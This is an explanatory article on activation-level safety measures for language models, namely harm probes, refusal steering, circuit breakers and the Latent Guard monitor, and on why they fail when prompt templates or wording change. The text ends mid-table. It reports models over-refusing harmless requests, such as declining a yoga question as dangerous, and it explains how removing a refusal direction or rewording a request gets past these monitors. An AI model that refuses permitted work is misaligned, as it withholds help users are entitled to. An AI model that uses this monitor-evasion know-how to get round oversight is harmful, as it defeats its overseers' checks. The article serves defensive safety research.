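# Activation-level safeguards in language models under changes of prompt template and wording

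## Safeguards that work on a model's activations, and the parts of a prompt

An activation-level safeguard is a safety measure that reads, changes or trains on a large language model's activations, the vectors of numbers the model computes internally for each piece of text it processes. More familiar protections work on text. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and many add filters that examine what the user typed or what the model wrote. Despite these protections, a harmful request that fails in its plain form sometimes succeeds after the user rephrases it or puts it in an unusual format.

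Around 2023, researchers began to look for safeguards that work on a model's internal activations. A harmful request can be worded in countless ways, but to answer it, the model has to represent what the user wants and then compose the harmful content. A safeguard that acts on these internal processes should therefore work regardless of the wording. Whether it does depends partly on which activations it uses, because a prompt contains more than the user's sentence, and at some positions in the prompt the model has not yet read the whole request.

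### Tokens, layers and activations

A program called a tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer ones, or punctuation marks. The language model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) explains that each layer combines its own result with the input it received, so later layers build on earlier ones. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, one of the models in the study, has 40 layers, and each activation consists of 5,120 numbers. From the activation at the last position of the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. It then appends one token to the text and repeats the process.

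Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer in two steps. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the activation of the token at position $i$ on entering layer $l$, then

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

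The first step, attention, is the only one that moves information between tokens. The second, a small neural network, works on each position separately. The subscript $1{:}i$ means that attention at position $i$ draws only on positions 1 to $i$. This matters for safeguards because the activation at a word cannot reflect anything that comes after it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a harmless request asking how to kill the lights in one's room. At the word "kill", the activation can reflect "how to kill" and whatever preceded it, but at no layer can it reflect that the object is a set of lights.

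### A request inside a chat template

Before a chat model receives a user's message, software places a fixed set of tokens around it, called a chat template. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the guide to this feature in a widely used software library, explains that every language model continues a sequence of tokens, whether or not its developers trained it for conversation. The template's tokens therefore mark where the user's message begins and ends and where the reply should start. Each family of models has its own template.

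Arditi and colleagues tested their method on the harmless request "List three benefits that yoga has on physical health." Suppose, for simplicity, that each word, the full stop and each marker in the template is one token. The model then receives thirteen tokens.

| Position | Token | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a marker that opens the user's turn | template |
| 2–10 | List, three, benefits, that, yoga, has, on, physical, health | request |
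| 11 | the full stop | request (last instruction token) |
| 12 | a marker that closes the user's turn | template |
| 13 | a marker that opens the model's reply | template (last template token) |

Position 11 is the last instruction token, the final token of the user's request. Because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, this is the first position where an activation can represent the whole request. At position 6, the token "yoga", the activation cannot reflect the words "physical health", which come later. Activations at positions 12 and 13 can represent the full request along with the template's markers. Position 13 is the last template token, where the model computes the first word of its reply, so the activation there also bears on the upcoming response.

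An activation at position 11 or later can represent the whole request, but this does not establish what it does represent. Zhao and colleagues argue that, of the two marked positions, the last instruction token encodes harmfulness and the last template token encodes refusal. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) treats any internal harm score as a mixture of a judgment of the request and a plan (the model's inclination to refuse it).

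Real templates vary more than the table shows. Llama 2's template encloses the instruction between an opening and a closing marker and has no separate marker for the reply. Other templates spread a marker over several tokens, or put a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) before the user's message. It is also easy to make small mistakes when assembling the sequence. Hugging Face warns in its guide that a template should already include all the special tokens a model needs, and that software that adds them again can hurt the model's performance. The guide also documents a setting that controls whether the prompt ends with the marker for the reply. This setting changes which token a safeguard reads at "the last position".

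### Harm probes, steering and representation rerouting

A harm probe reads activations and leaves the model as it is. It is a small classifier, trained on activations from harmful and harmless examples, and in its simplest form it computes a weighted sum

$$s = w^\top x + b$$

from an activation $x$ and raises a flag when $s$ exceeds a threshold. The weights $w$ and the offset $b$ come from training; the threshold is a choice. Probes can read the prompt, the reply or both. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained theirs on the tokens of replies, using activations from the sixteenth layer of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and from the final layer of Llama 3 8B. One version was linear, as above, and another was a small neural network. If the probe flagged any token while the model was writing, the system stopped the reply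 and put a refusal in its place.

Steering changes activations while the model runs. It needs a vector that stands for the behaviour in question, and the commonest way to find one is the difference of means. Arditi and colleagues collected 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at each template position after the instruction. For layer $l$ and position $i$ they computed

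$$\mu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad \nu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation over the harmful set and $\nu$ the average over the harmless set. This gives one candidate vector for every pairing of a layer with a position. They tested each candidate on another 32 instructions of each type. The refusal direction, $r$, is the candidate that best controlled refusal while disturbing the model least.

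There are two basic ways to use it. The first adds a scaled copy of the vector to an activation, and the second removes whatever component the activation has along it:

$$x' = x + \alpha r \qquad \text{and} \qquad x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top x,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and $\hat{r}$ is $r$ rescaled to length 1. Take an activation with only two numbers, $x = (3, 4)$, and let $r = \hat{r} = (1, 0)$. Adding with $\alpha = 2$ gives $(5, 4)$. Removal gives $(0, 4)$, and nothing along the first axis remains. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) describes the usual convention for the sign: a positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards refusal and a negative one towards compliance, and the addition continues at every token the model generates.

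In June 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction of this sort strongly affected refusal in all 13 open chat models they examined, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, all now old. Removing the direction at every layer and position sharply reduced refusals on 100 harmful instructions that the models had almost always refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, which had previously answered the yoga request, now declined it because yoga could be dangerous. The experiment is good evidence that the direction causally affects refusal, because the researchers intervened on it rather than only observing a correlation. It is weaker evidence that the direction represents harm, because adding it also made the models refuse harmless requests.

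As a safeguard, then, plain addition is useless: the model turns away everybody. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark of steering methods, left it out of their tests for that reason. Lee and colleagues proposed a remedy in September 2024, which they call conditional activation steering. It uses a second vector $c$, the condition vector, to decide whether to apply the first:

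$$x' = x + f\big(\mathrm{sim}(x, \mathrm{proj}_c\, x)\big)\cdot \alpha v, \qquad \mathrm{sim}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}, \qquad \mathrm{proj}_c\, x = \frac{c \cdot x}{c \cdot c}\, c.$$

The vector $v$ is the steering vector, here one for refusal. The function $f$ equals 1 when the cosine similarity exceeds a threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise, though at some layers the comparison runs the other way. Since the projection lies along $c$, the similarity is just the absolute cosine of the angle between $x$ and $c$. For $x = (3, 4)$ and $c = (1, 0)$ it comes to $3/5$, or 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 would switch the steering on. (The published method also passes the projection through a squashing function, which makes the values behave more predictably.)

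To build a condition vector for harmful requests of all kinds, Lee and colleagues machine-generated 90 harmful prompts for each of 45 categories of harm and paired each prompt with a harmless instruction. They averaged the activations over all tokens of each prompt, then used the main axis of variation between the two groups instead of the difference of their means. They set the remaining parameters by searching over layers and thresholds. The resulting steering is selective, but it depends on a classifier of activations, so it is subject to the same errors as a probe. Siu and colleagues had this problem when they used the technique to reduce social bias. The bias prompts were too similar to the ordinary instructions they had used for calibration, so the steering came on when it should have stayed off.

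Representation rerouting, which Zou and colleagues introduced in June 2024 under the name of circuit breaking, alters the model permanently. It fine-tunes the model so that the activations which accompany harmful output no longer resemble their former selves. Training draws on two collections of text: a circuit breaker set, whose examples produce the activations to be disrupted, and a retain set of ordinary conversation that should stay as it was. Writing $\mathrm{rep}_{\text{orig}}$ for the original model's activations and $\mathrm{rep}_{\text{cb}}$ for those of the model in training, the two losses are

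$$L_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{sim}(\mathrm{rep}_{\text{orig}}(x_s), \mathrm{rep}_{\text{cb}}(x_s))\big), \qquad L_r = \big\|\mathrm{rep}_{\text{orig}}(x_r) - \mathrm{rep}_{\text{cb}}(x_r)\big\|_2,$$

with $x_s$ from the circuit breaker set and $x_r$ from the retain set. Minimising the first turns the new activations away from the old until they stand at right angles; the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, stops the push there. Minimising the second keeps harmless activations in place. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two. All the weight falls on $L_s$ at the start and moves gradually towards $L_r$, until at the end the two count equally. A model treated in this way that starts to write something harmful tends to break off into a refusal or into incoherent text.

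Models such as Llama 3 already refused most harmful requests, so the requests in the circuit breaker set usually didn't produce the activations that the method targets. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the harmful requests from that set and trained on the harmful replies alone. They also added extra examples of refusals to Llama 3's retain set so that the model would keep refusing.

### Why researchers expected these safeguards to be robust

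Zou and colleagues made the strongest case for these safeguards in the same 2024 paper. They argued that attackers can keep inventing new ways to ask for harmful output, and that a defence trained against one attack often fails against the next. But the activations a model uses to generate a harmful output are, in their words, "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". A defence that works on those activations would therefore need no knowledge of attacks. Its designers would have to cover a well-defined set of harmful outputs rather than an unlimited set of inputs.

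They also argued that because a model writes a long reply in many steps, an attacker has to keep control through all of them, while the defence needs to interrupt the reply only once. Their first results agreed with the theory. On Llama 3 8B, rerouting cut the average rate of harmful compliance from 38.1% to 3.8% over ten test settings, nine of which were attacks absent from training.

A more general expectation rested on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode concepts as directions in activation space. If harmfulness is a direction, then every harmful request should have a large component along it, however the user phrases the request. Recent work still takes a similar view. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with fine-tuning and with prompting, which means controlling a model through written instructions.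 It criticises prompting for its sensitivity to phrasing and to the order of examples. It rates steering by difference of means higher for reliability, a criterion that includes stable behaviour when the input varies. The paper claims only that concepts are approximately linear, and that this approximate linearity is stable and widespread enough for interventions to work.

These arguments cover less than they seem to. Zou and colleagues' claim concerns the activations that produce a harmful output. A probe that reads the last instruction token instead uses activations that represent the request, which attention builds from the user's words. The argument about outputs does not show that these activations stay the same when the wording changes. Even for outputs, protection that does not depend on the attack can still depend on the training data. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category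 of harm and tested on others, protection depended largely on how similar the categories were. They also noted that the attackers in their probe tests did not know about the probe, and that their work on text covered single exchanges, not longer conversations.

The difference of means captures every way in which the two sets of examples differ on average. If the harmful examples contain more violent verbs than the harmless ones, or are more often phrased as questions, the vector will reflect those properties along with whatever harmfulness it captures. These are surface features, meaning that they can change while the harmfulness of the request stays the same. The template also affects the vector, because the averages are taken at particular positions in one particular format.

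### Measuring whether a safeguard works

Attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that obtain a harmful answer. Studies measure it differently, and the differences can matter. *What Drives Representation Steering?* counts completions that bypass refusal, while Siu and colleagues use a separate model to judge whether the reply complies with the harmful request. For part of their work, Arditi and colleagues reported two scores, one based on a search for stock phrases of apology and the other on a classifier that judged whether the reply was unsafe. They used both because a phrase search cannot show whether a reply without an apology is harmful or even coherent. This distinction matters for rerouting because a rerouted model can produce nonsense, which is not a refusal but is of no use to the attacker.

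The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that a safeguard flags or a model refuses. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, often because they contain alarming words, as the question about killing the lights does. An attack success rate is not very informative without a false-alarm rate, since a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Zou and colleagues therefore set the threshold of their probes so that the false-alarm rate on a collection of real user conversations roughly matched that of the rerouted model. On Llama 3, both rates were 6.2%, compared with 2.2% for the model without either safeguard.

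AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For example, a probe might score four harmful and four harmless requests from 0 to 100 and flag anything above 50. The invented scores below show this probe under its original conditions and after two different changes to the prompts.

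| Condition | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | AUROC | Harmful flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 90, 80, 70, 40 | 60, 30, 20, 10 | 0.94 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Every score halved | 45, 40, 35, 20 | 30, 15, 10, 5 | 0.94 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Order scrambled | 80, 60, 30, 10 | 70, 55, 40, 20 | 0.50 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The harmful and harmless requests can be paired in sixteen ways. In the first row, the harmful request scores higher in fifteen of these pairs, so the AUROC is 0.94. The probe misses one harmful request, so the attack success rate is 25% if the model answers everything the probe lets through. The false-alarm rate is also 25%. Halving every score preserves their order, so the AUROC stays the same, but the probe now flags nothing and the attack success rate rises to 100%. This is a calibration failure, and lowering the threshold to 25 fully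 corrects it. The last row shows a ranking failure, which changing the threshold cannot fix because harmful requests no longer score above harmless ones.

A safeguard that has stopped working at its deployed threshold can therefore still have a high published AUROC, and a low attack success rate under one set of prompts does not show that the rate will be low under another. Anyone deciding whether to rely on such a safeguard needs to know whether it still works when the template tokens around a user's request change, and whether it still works when the template stays the same but the user words the request differently.

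## Choosing where to read the activations

Anyone building a harm probe has to choose which token position it reads. The obvious candidates are the last instruction token and the last template token, since the model has read the whole request by then. In July 2025, Zhao and colleagues reported that models encode harmfulness mainly at the last instruction token and refusal mainly at the last template token. If they are right, a probe at the last template token mostly measures whether the model is about to refuse, so it is of little help when the model is about to wrongly refuse or comply.

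### Evidence that models encode harm and refusal separately

On ordinary prompts the two signals are hard to tell apart, because a well-trained model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore studied harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless requests that it had refused. They used Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B, all released in 2023 or 2024. At each layer they averaged the activations for refused harmful requests and, separately, for accepted harmless ones, then checked which average the activations for these exceptions resembled more.

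At the last instruction token, activations for accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests, and activations for refused harmless requests resembled those for other harmless ones. At the last template token, activations grouped by whether the model accepted or refused the request. Zhao and colleagues also tried the two tokens before the end of the instruction and every template token after it. The last instruction token was the only position where both accepted harmful requests and refused harmless ones grouped by harmfulness in all three models.

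To test whether the two signals also have different effects, they turned each into a steering vector. The harmfulness direction was the difference of means at the last instruction token, and the refusal direction was the difference between refused and accepted requests at the last template token. The two directions were nearly perpendicular on Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, but adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. At the best layer of Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time, and adding the refusal direction did so 100% of the time.

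Both directions led to refusals, so Zhao and colleagues devised a task in which recognising harm calls for a "yes". After the request, they asked whether the prompt could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The model normally answered "No" for harmless requests. Adding the harmfulness direction changed many of these answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

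This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because a direction that only promoted refusal would not make a model say "Certainly". However, the comparison is weaker because Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question but had to add the refusal direction to every token, since it had almost no effect when added to the instruction alone. They present their work as an existence proof on small models and acknowledge that harmfulness and refusal could also be interleaved in ways they did not examine.

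Later studies found a similar separation in other settings. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported it in five model families in *HARC*, a paper on a training method that links the two directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions overlapped most around layer 12 and diverged in the late layers. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) extended the comparison to multi-turn conversations. In most settings, directions taken from the instruction tokens separated harmful conversations better than those taken from the template position, though the paper calls the two representations only "partially distinct".

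### How Latent Guard works

Zhao and colleagues built a monitor on their finding and called it Latent Guard. It reads the last instruction token at every layer and asks whether the activation points more in the direction of the average harmful request or of the average harmless one. With $\mu^{(l)}$ and $\nu^{(l)}$ for those two averages at layer $l$, and $L$ for the number of layers, the score is

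$$\Delta(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu^{(l)}\big) - \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \nu^{(l)}\big)\Big].$$

Latent Guard flags the request if the score is positive. Suppose that at one layer the activation is $(3, 4)$, the harmful average is $(0, 1)$ and the harmless average is $(1, 0)$. The cosines are 0.8 and 0.6, so this layer contributes their difference, 0.2. If a second layer contributes −0.1, the score is the average, 0.05, and Latent Guard still flags the request. Cosines depend only on direction, so doubling the length of the activations does not change the score.

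Latent Guard needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to compute the averages, and it adds little computation because it uses activations that the model already produces before writing the first word of its reply. Zhao and colleagues compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model with 8 billion parameters that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Latent Guard correctly classified 78.5% to 100% of the harmless requests that the chat models had wrongly refused, depending on the model, while Llama Guard 3 correctly classified 50% to 84.4%. Latent Guard caught 54.6% to 93.9% of the harmful requests that the models had accepted, and Llama Guard 3 caught 37.3% to 59.4%, although Llama Guard 3 did better on Qwen2.

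These results did not hold for every kind of text. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version of Latent Guard caught 20% to 51% of harmful examples, depending on the category. It caught 83% to 95% after Zhao and colleagues added a small number of harmful examples from the same source to the harmful average.

The choice of examples may matter so much because the harmfulness direction varies with the category of harm. In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues computed a separate harmfulness direction for each category and found that these directions differed more than the corresponding refusal directions. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those of the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. They then tried to reverse the model's answers about harm for requests in that category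 by subtracting a harmfulness direction. Subtracting the category's own direction worked every time, while subtracting the direction for political campaigning worked in 32% of cases and subtracting the average over all categories in 52%. Latent Guard also relies on an average, so it may respond weakly to kinds of harm that its examples leave out.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on up to 400 examples to accept harmful requests. The models began to comply, but their Latent Guard scores for harmful requests hardly changed. This is consistent with the score reflecting harmfulness rather than the decision to refuse. The evidence is not conclusive, because a refusal direction also still worked after the same fine-tuning.

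### Judgment and plan

The case for Latent Guard rests on its score being independent of the model's decision. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this assumption in October 2026. They write any harm score $s_m$ computed from the activations of a model $m$ as

$$s_m(x) = a_m J_m(x) + b_m P_m(x) + \varepsilon.$$

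$J_m$ is the judgment, an assessment of the request based on features such as its topic, the act it asks for and its context. $P_m$ is the plan, which increases with the probability that the model will refuse. The weights $a_m$ and $b_m$ determine how much the judgment and the plan contribute to the score, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Mishra and colleagues call a monitor faithful to the extent that the judgment dominates its score.

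An invented example shows why the weights matter. Two monitors flag any score above 0.5. One weights the judgment at 0.8 and the plan at 0.2, and the other does the reverse.

| Request | Judgment | Plan | Score, mostly judgment | Score, mostly plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, and the model refuses | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Harmful, but the user has talked the model out of refusing | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
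| Harmless, but the model refuses | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

The two monitors give the same score on a harmful request that the model refuses, but they differ when the model wrongly complies or wrongly refuses. If a persuasive framing makes the model less inclined to refuse, it also lowers the plan-dominated score, so that monitor misses the harmful requests it was meant to catch. When the model refuses a harmless request, the same monitor raises a false alarm.

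A plan-dominated score can still be useful because, unlike the reply itself, it can show that the model came close to refusing before it answered. A monitor that uses this score may therefore catch some requests that the model went on to answer, but it cannot catch a request that the model is fully willing to answer.

In a well-trained model, harm and refusal go together on most prompts, so a score that reflects only the model's judgment of harm and one that reflects only its plan to refuse would both detect harm well. Detection accuracy therefore does not show how much weight a score gives to each. The weights cannot be estimated directly either, because the model forms its plan from many of the same features of the request that it uses to judge harm.

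### Testing which signal a score carries

Mishra and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models. If a score at the last instruction token reflects only the request, it should not help explain why one model refuses a prompt that most others answer. They tested 15 instruction-tuned models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, with up to 32 billion parameters, on 410 harmful and 638 harmless prompts. The models refused between 198 and 340 of the harmful prompts and between 23 and 123 of the harmless ones, so there were many disagreements to study.

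Mishra and colleagues built a separate Latent Guard for each model, using 100 harmful requests that the model had refused and 100 harmless ones that it had answered. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. They kept the full chat template throughout. Zhao and colleagues had identified some accepted requests by removing the template tokens after the instruction, but when Mishra and colleagues repeated that step, the models had not complied with many of the extra requests counted as accepted.

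One test is a regression that predicts whether model $m$ refuses a prompt:

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\Pr(r_m = 1 \mid x) = \beta_0 + \beta_h\, y + \beta_s\, s_m + \beta_C\, C_m.$$

Here $r_m$ is 1 if the model refuses, $y$ is the harm label, and $C_m$ is the consensus, the share of the other models that refuse the same prompt. With $y$ and $C_m$ held fixed, an increase of one standard deviation in the score multiplies the odds of refusal by $e^{\beta_s}$.

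For Latent Guard at the last instruction token, that factor was 2.4 before Mishra and colleagues added the consensus and 1.15 with the consensus held fixed. A score computed without access to the model can still have a factor slightly above 1, because the consensus measures how many models refuse a prompt, not how strongly they lean towards refusal. A text classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs still had a factor of 1.09 to 1.14. By this measure, the activations at the last instruction token contained hardly more information about the individual model's decision than the text did.

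The within-class AUROC is calculated separately for harmful and harmless prompts. Among harmful prompts, for example, it is the probability that a prompt the model refused scores higher than one it answered. Since the compared prompts have the same harm label, a value well above 0.5 suggests that the score is related to refusal. That relation may still come from the prompts themselves, because most models refuse the more blatant harmful requests. Mishra and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation using only pairs in which the same share of other models had refused each prompt.

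Their main measure, the symmetric disagreement statistic, uses only the prompts on which two models disagree. Take models A and B, and keep the prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the probability that, on A's score, a prompt that A refused ranks above one that B refused. Let $\pi_{BA}$ be the equivalent for B's score and B's refusals. The statistic is

$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1.$$

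Suppose the two scores are the same score, which depends only on the request. If it ranks A's refusals above B's in 70% of pairs, it must rank B's above A's in the remaining 30%. The result is 0.70 + 0.30 − 1 = 0. Any other split would also give zero, so features of the wording that affect both models in the same way cannot produce a positive value. Now suppose each score follows its own model's behaviour. A's score ranks A's refusals higher in 75% of pairs, and B's score ranks B's refusals higher in 70%. The result is 0.75 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.45.

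For comparison, Mishra and colleagues calculated the statistic on the same prompts for a score that should reflect almost only the model's plan: its probability of beginning the reply with a typical refusal word. The result was 0.45. It was below 1 because the first word does not always predict the whole reply, and the list of phrases sometimes mislabels replies.

The table shows Latent Guard's results at the two positions. The figures are medians over models, except the disagreement statistic, which is a median over pairs of models.

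| Test | Last instruction token | Last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Within-class AUROC, harmful prompts | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| The same, with consensus held fixed | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Within-class AUROC, harmless prompts | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| The same, with consensus held fixed | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Symmetric disagreement statistic | 0.04 | 0.23 |

At the last template token, the score clearly follows the individual model's decision, and its disagreement statistic is about half that of the first-word score. At the last instruction token, the statistic is less than a tenth, though its 95% confidence interval, 0.02 to 0.06, excludes zero. These medians leave out OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen2.5-3B because an audit showed that most of their refusal labels were wrong on the prompts where they disagreed with other models.

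The separation was least complete for harmless prompts. With consensus held fixed, the score at the last instruction token still distinguished a model's own over-refusals in 6 of the 15 models, and most of those 6 refused unusually often. This is a practical weakness, because a monitor meant to correct over-refusal has to rate a harmless prompt as harmless even when the model refuses it.

Latent Guard can give different results at the two positions for the same prompt. In one harmless example, a user asked for four synonyms for "happy" that they could "murder" in an essay. Llama 3 8B answered, and Latent Guard raised a false alarm only when it read the last instruction token. Gemma 3 12B refused, and Latent Guard raised a false alarm only at the last template token. A mostly faithful score can therefore still be wrong, and its faithfulness doesn't show how well Latent Guard detects harmful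 requests at that position once they have been reworded.

### Depth, training and reasoning

What a score contains depends on the layers read as well as the token position, and Latent Guard averages over all layers. When Mishra and colleagues computed the disagreement statistic one layer at a time at the last template token, it was at most 0.01 in the first 30% of the model's depth and between 0.23 and 0.26 beyond 70%. On a second set of prompts, made by rewording existing requests, the coupling to the decision began to rise at 40% to 50% of the depth, which would be around layers 16 to 20 in a 40-layer model. A probe that reads the last template token in an early layer is therefore about as independent of the decision as one that reads the last instruction token.

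Training data can also make a probe track the plan less closely. On the reworded prompts, Latent Guard had a disagreement statistic of 0.42 at the last template token. Probes at the same position had statistics between 0.12 and 0.18 when trained on 500 or 2,000 examples per class, which Mishra and colleagues had labelled by harm and had not selected by the model's behaviour.

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, describe a mechanism that fits the pattern across layers. They compared 18 pairs of models, each a base model and its developer's version trained to follow instructions. In every layer, they examined what attention and the small neural network, or MLP, each added to the activations. Attention in early layers did most to make harmful and harmless prompts distinguishable, while the MLPs in late layers did most to shift the model towards refusal words when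 the prompt was harmful.

Instruction training mainly affected refusal. Harmful and harmless prompts were already distinguishable in the base models, and training did not systematically make them easier to distinguish. But the MLPs' net push towards refusal increased in all 18 pairs. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the MLP contributions favouring refusal before training and 64% after. When Weng and colleagues intervened on attention in earlier layers, the model's leaning towards refusal changed, and restoring the later MLP outputs to their original values removed much of that change. This suggests that the judgment of harmfulness feeds into the plan to refuse, which would explain why the two are so closely related on ordinary prompts.

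In models that write out their reasoning before they answer, the last template token comes before the reasoning, and the answer may begin hundreds of tokens later. Weng and colleagues studied six such models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. Harmfulness remained detectable during the reasoning, though less clearly than at its boundaries. The push towards refusal was weak at all three points they sampled within the reasoning and became strong only just before the answer. Mishra and colleagues had switched reasoning off in two of their Qwen3 models, so their results for the last template token apply to models that answer immediately. For a model that reasons first, the nearest equivalent is probably the start of the answer.

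### A plan that all the models share

Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons between models reveal a plan only where it differs from one model to another. If developers train their models on similar examples of refusal, the models may acquire a common inclination to refuse certain requests. A score that tracked this inclination would look like a judgment of the request, because its disagreement statistic would be zero and holding the consensus fixed would remove the inclination from the other two tests.

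The plans differ, since each pair of models disagreed on 115 to 317 of the 1,048 prompts. A large common component is still plausible. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that small models with different pretraining data but the same safety training failed on largely similar prompts, with an average correlation of 0.78.

When Zhao and colleagues asked models a question about harm, their harmfulness direction made the models answer "Certainly", whereas an inclination to refuse should have favoured "No". This is some evidence that a shared plan is not the whole explanation. But they reported the experiment for only two models, Qwen2 and Llama 3, both from before 2025, and Mishra and colleagues did not include it in their tests across models.

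The signal at the last instruction token may reflect how openly harmful a request sounds, rather than a plan or any deeper judgment of harm. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) attributes much of the overlap between monitors and refusals to this explicitness, since both respond to requests that sound openly harmful. Mishra and colleagues think this explanation fits their results there well. A score based on explicit wording would be as independent of any one model's decision as a true judgment of harm, and it would pass all three of their tests. However, it would drop if a user made the same harmful request in milder language.

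## Testing a safeguard under a different prompt template

A safeguard can become less accurate even when users word their requests exactly as before, because the tokens around the request can change. This usually happens for ordinary reasons, such as a developer moving to a new version of a model with its own chat template. An application may leave out the system prompt, or its operator may rewrite it. Software that serves several models may put every request into one generic format instead of each model's own. Switching off a model's reasoning block can also change the tokens just before the reply.

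The effect of a template change depends on where in the prompt it falls. Tokens cannot attend to later positions, so replacing the two markers after the full stop in the yoga example cannot change any activation at the full stop. A harm probe that reads this last instruction token therefore gives the same score as before, provided the tokenizer still splits the request into the same tokens. A different system prompt or opening marker comes before the request, so it can change every activation from that point on. Changes on either side of the request can affect a probe that reads the last template token. They can also affect safeguards that work on the reply, such as representation rerouting, because the reply's tokens attend to the whole prompt.

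### Changing only the template

In a controlled test, the tester changes only the template and keeps the model and the safeguard fixed. The tester runs the same harmful and harmless requests in both templates and records four results.

| Template | Safeguard | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Original | As fitted | Accuracy before the change |
| New | Unchanged | Accuracy in use if nobody notices the change |
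| New | Same weights, new threshold | How much of the loss comes from calibration |
| New | Refitted | Whether the activations still contain the information |

The tester should use one set of requests both to choose the new threshold and to refit the safeguard, and measure accuracy on another set, or the recovery will look better than it is. In steering, the strength $\alpha$ plays a similar role to the threshold, and conditional steering also has a threshold. A rerouted model has neither, so refitting it means repeating the fine-tuning with the new template.

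Changing the template can accidentally change which token a safeguard reads. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes that the number of template tokens differs between models, which can change the best position for extracting a steering vector. A probe set to read the third token from the end may therefore read a template marker under one template and a word of the request under another. The tester should identify the position by its role, such as the last instruction token, and check the actual token sequence.

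The tester should also record whether the model refuses each request in each format. Mishra and colleagues found that scores at the last template token mostly track whether the model refuses. A lower score there may therefore mean only that the new template has made the model more likely to answer.

### Calibration failure and ranking failure

An invented example shows how different the two kinds of failure look. Suppose that a harm probe's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for each class. The mean is +2 for harmful requests and −2 for harmless ones, and the probe flags anything above 0. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one then has a mean of $\Delta = 4$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so

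$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(2.83) = 0.998,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The table shows what happens if a new template lowers every score by 2.5, and what happens if it instead shrinks the gap between the means to 0.8.

| Condition | Threshold | AUROC | Harmful flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
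| Original template | 0 | 0.998 | 98% | 2% |
| Every score lowered by 2.5 | 0 | 0.998 | 31% | under 0.1% |
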